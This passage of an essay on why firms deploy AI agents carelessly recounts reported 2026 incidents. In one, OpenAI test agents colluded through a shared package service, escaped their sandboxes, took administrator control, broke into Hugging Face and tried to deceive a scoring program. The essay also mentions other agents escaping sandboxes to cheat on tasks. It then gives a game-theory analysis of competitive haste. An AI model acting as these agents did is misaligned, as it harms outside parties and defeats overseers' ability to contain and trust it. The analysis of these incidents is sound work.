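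It is unclear how often this happens. Intelligibberish's *OpenClaw's Month From Hell* (2026), an article on an anonymous website, reports that Meta and other companies banned OpenClaw from work computers in February. The bans suggest that managers expected employees to install it, but don't show how many did or how many stopped. If unapproved use is common, surveys of executives undercount agents and overstate how closely anyone supervises them. A firm with a strict approval process could look careful even though some of its employees use agents carelessly.

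### A company with much to lose

The judgment-proof model predicts that a company with large assets will take more care than one with little to lose. OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face even though OpenAI had a great deal of money and a valuable reputation at stake, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of that prediction.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was meant to work alone in a sandbox. It had turned off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability. But the agents shared a service called Artifactory, which supplied them with software packages, and they discovered that they could use it to leave one another messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)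 found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.)

Mistakes in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. The agents soon worked out how to produce the text that would prove success without solving the task. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their records and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

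OpenAI had several warnings, which it describes in its own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, and an internal team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
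| 5 July | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's working systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity |

OpenAI isolated the agents from the internet, repaired the flaws it found and reported one to Artifactory's developer. But it restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure, and it didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face until six days after it ended. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

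OpenAI says its incident-response leaders didn't realise how significant the agents' communication was. If so, the company misjudged the risk, as many OpenClaw users did. The explanation is also convenient for OpenAI, which California is suing, because failing to recognise a danger is easier to defend than knowingly accepting it. METR's investigation can't settle whether this explanation is true, because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, studied the agents' behaviour rather than the company's management, and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to analyse most of the records.

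Other large companies share OpenAI's problem. Meta reported in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, after a configuration error gave it internet access. Anthropic has reported agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

These incidents show that companies with much to lose can still take too little care. They don't show that rich companies are more careless than hobbyists, because AI companies run far more agents, test stronger models and publish many of their failures. OpenAI identified itself to Hugging Face, let outside investigators read more than a thousand of its agents' records and published an account of its mistakes. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents. An anonymous person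 whose agents had done the same could have deleted the records and said nothing.

### Competition as a reason for haste

A firm may also hurry because a rival will take its customers if it waits. Suppose two firms can each launch an agent now or spend six months testing it first. If they launch together, they split $10 million in profit equally, but if one launches first, it gets $8 million and the other gets $2 million. Launching without testing causes $2 million of expected harm, and the firm responsible pays for all of it. The table shows one firm's profit.

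| | Rival tests first | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests first | $5 million | $2 million |
| Firm launches now | $6 million | $3 million |

Whatever its rival does, the firm earns $1 million more by launching now. The rival faces the same choice, so both launch and earn $3 million each, although they would have earned $5 million each if both had tested. Each firm bears all the harm it causes, so s is 1 for both in the adoption condition. Competition makes them rush by increasing G, the gain from deploying.

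Competition and unpaid harm also reinforce each other. With these figures, a firm launches early if its own share of the expected harm is less than $3 million. If the expected harm is $4 million, a firm that bears all of it will wait, but a firm that bears half will launch because its share is only $2 million. Full liability would still slow some firms down in a competitive market, but it wouldn't stop them from launching when the prize for being first is large enough.

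There is little direct evidence that competition makes firms careless with agents. The haste that Arkose Labs found among defenders came from fear of attackers, not rival firms. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) predicts that companies will prefer fully autonomous agents and give up human approval. It infers this from software companies' growing investment in AI, not from data on how those companies supervise agents.

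OpenAI competes with several other laboratories to release better models, so pressure to finish its tests could explain why it resumed them on 7 July. But a company with no rivals might have done the same if it believed it had fixed the problem. Internal messages about the decision would be much better evidence than the timing.

Competition is a poor explanation for why most private users adopted OpenClaw. Andrew, for example, would not have lost customers by continuing to book his own gym classes. Competition may still have affected him indirectly, through the software he used. If users complain about restrictions and can easily switch to another agent, a developer has a reason to loosen them. If the developer does so, even a user with no competitors gets an agent that asks for permission less often.
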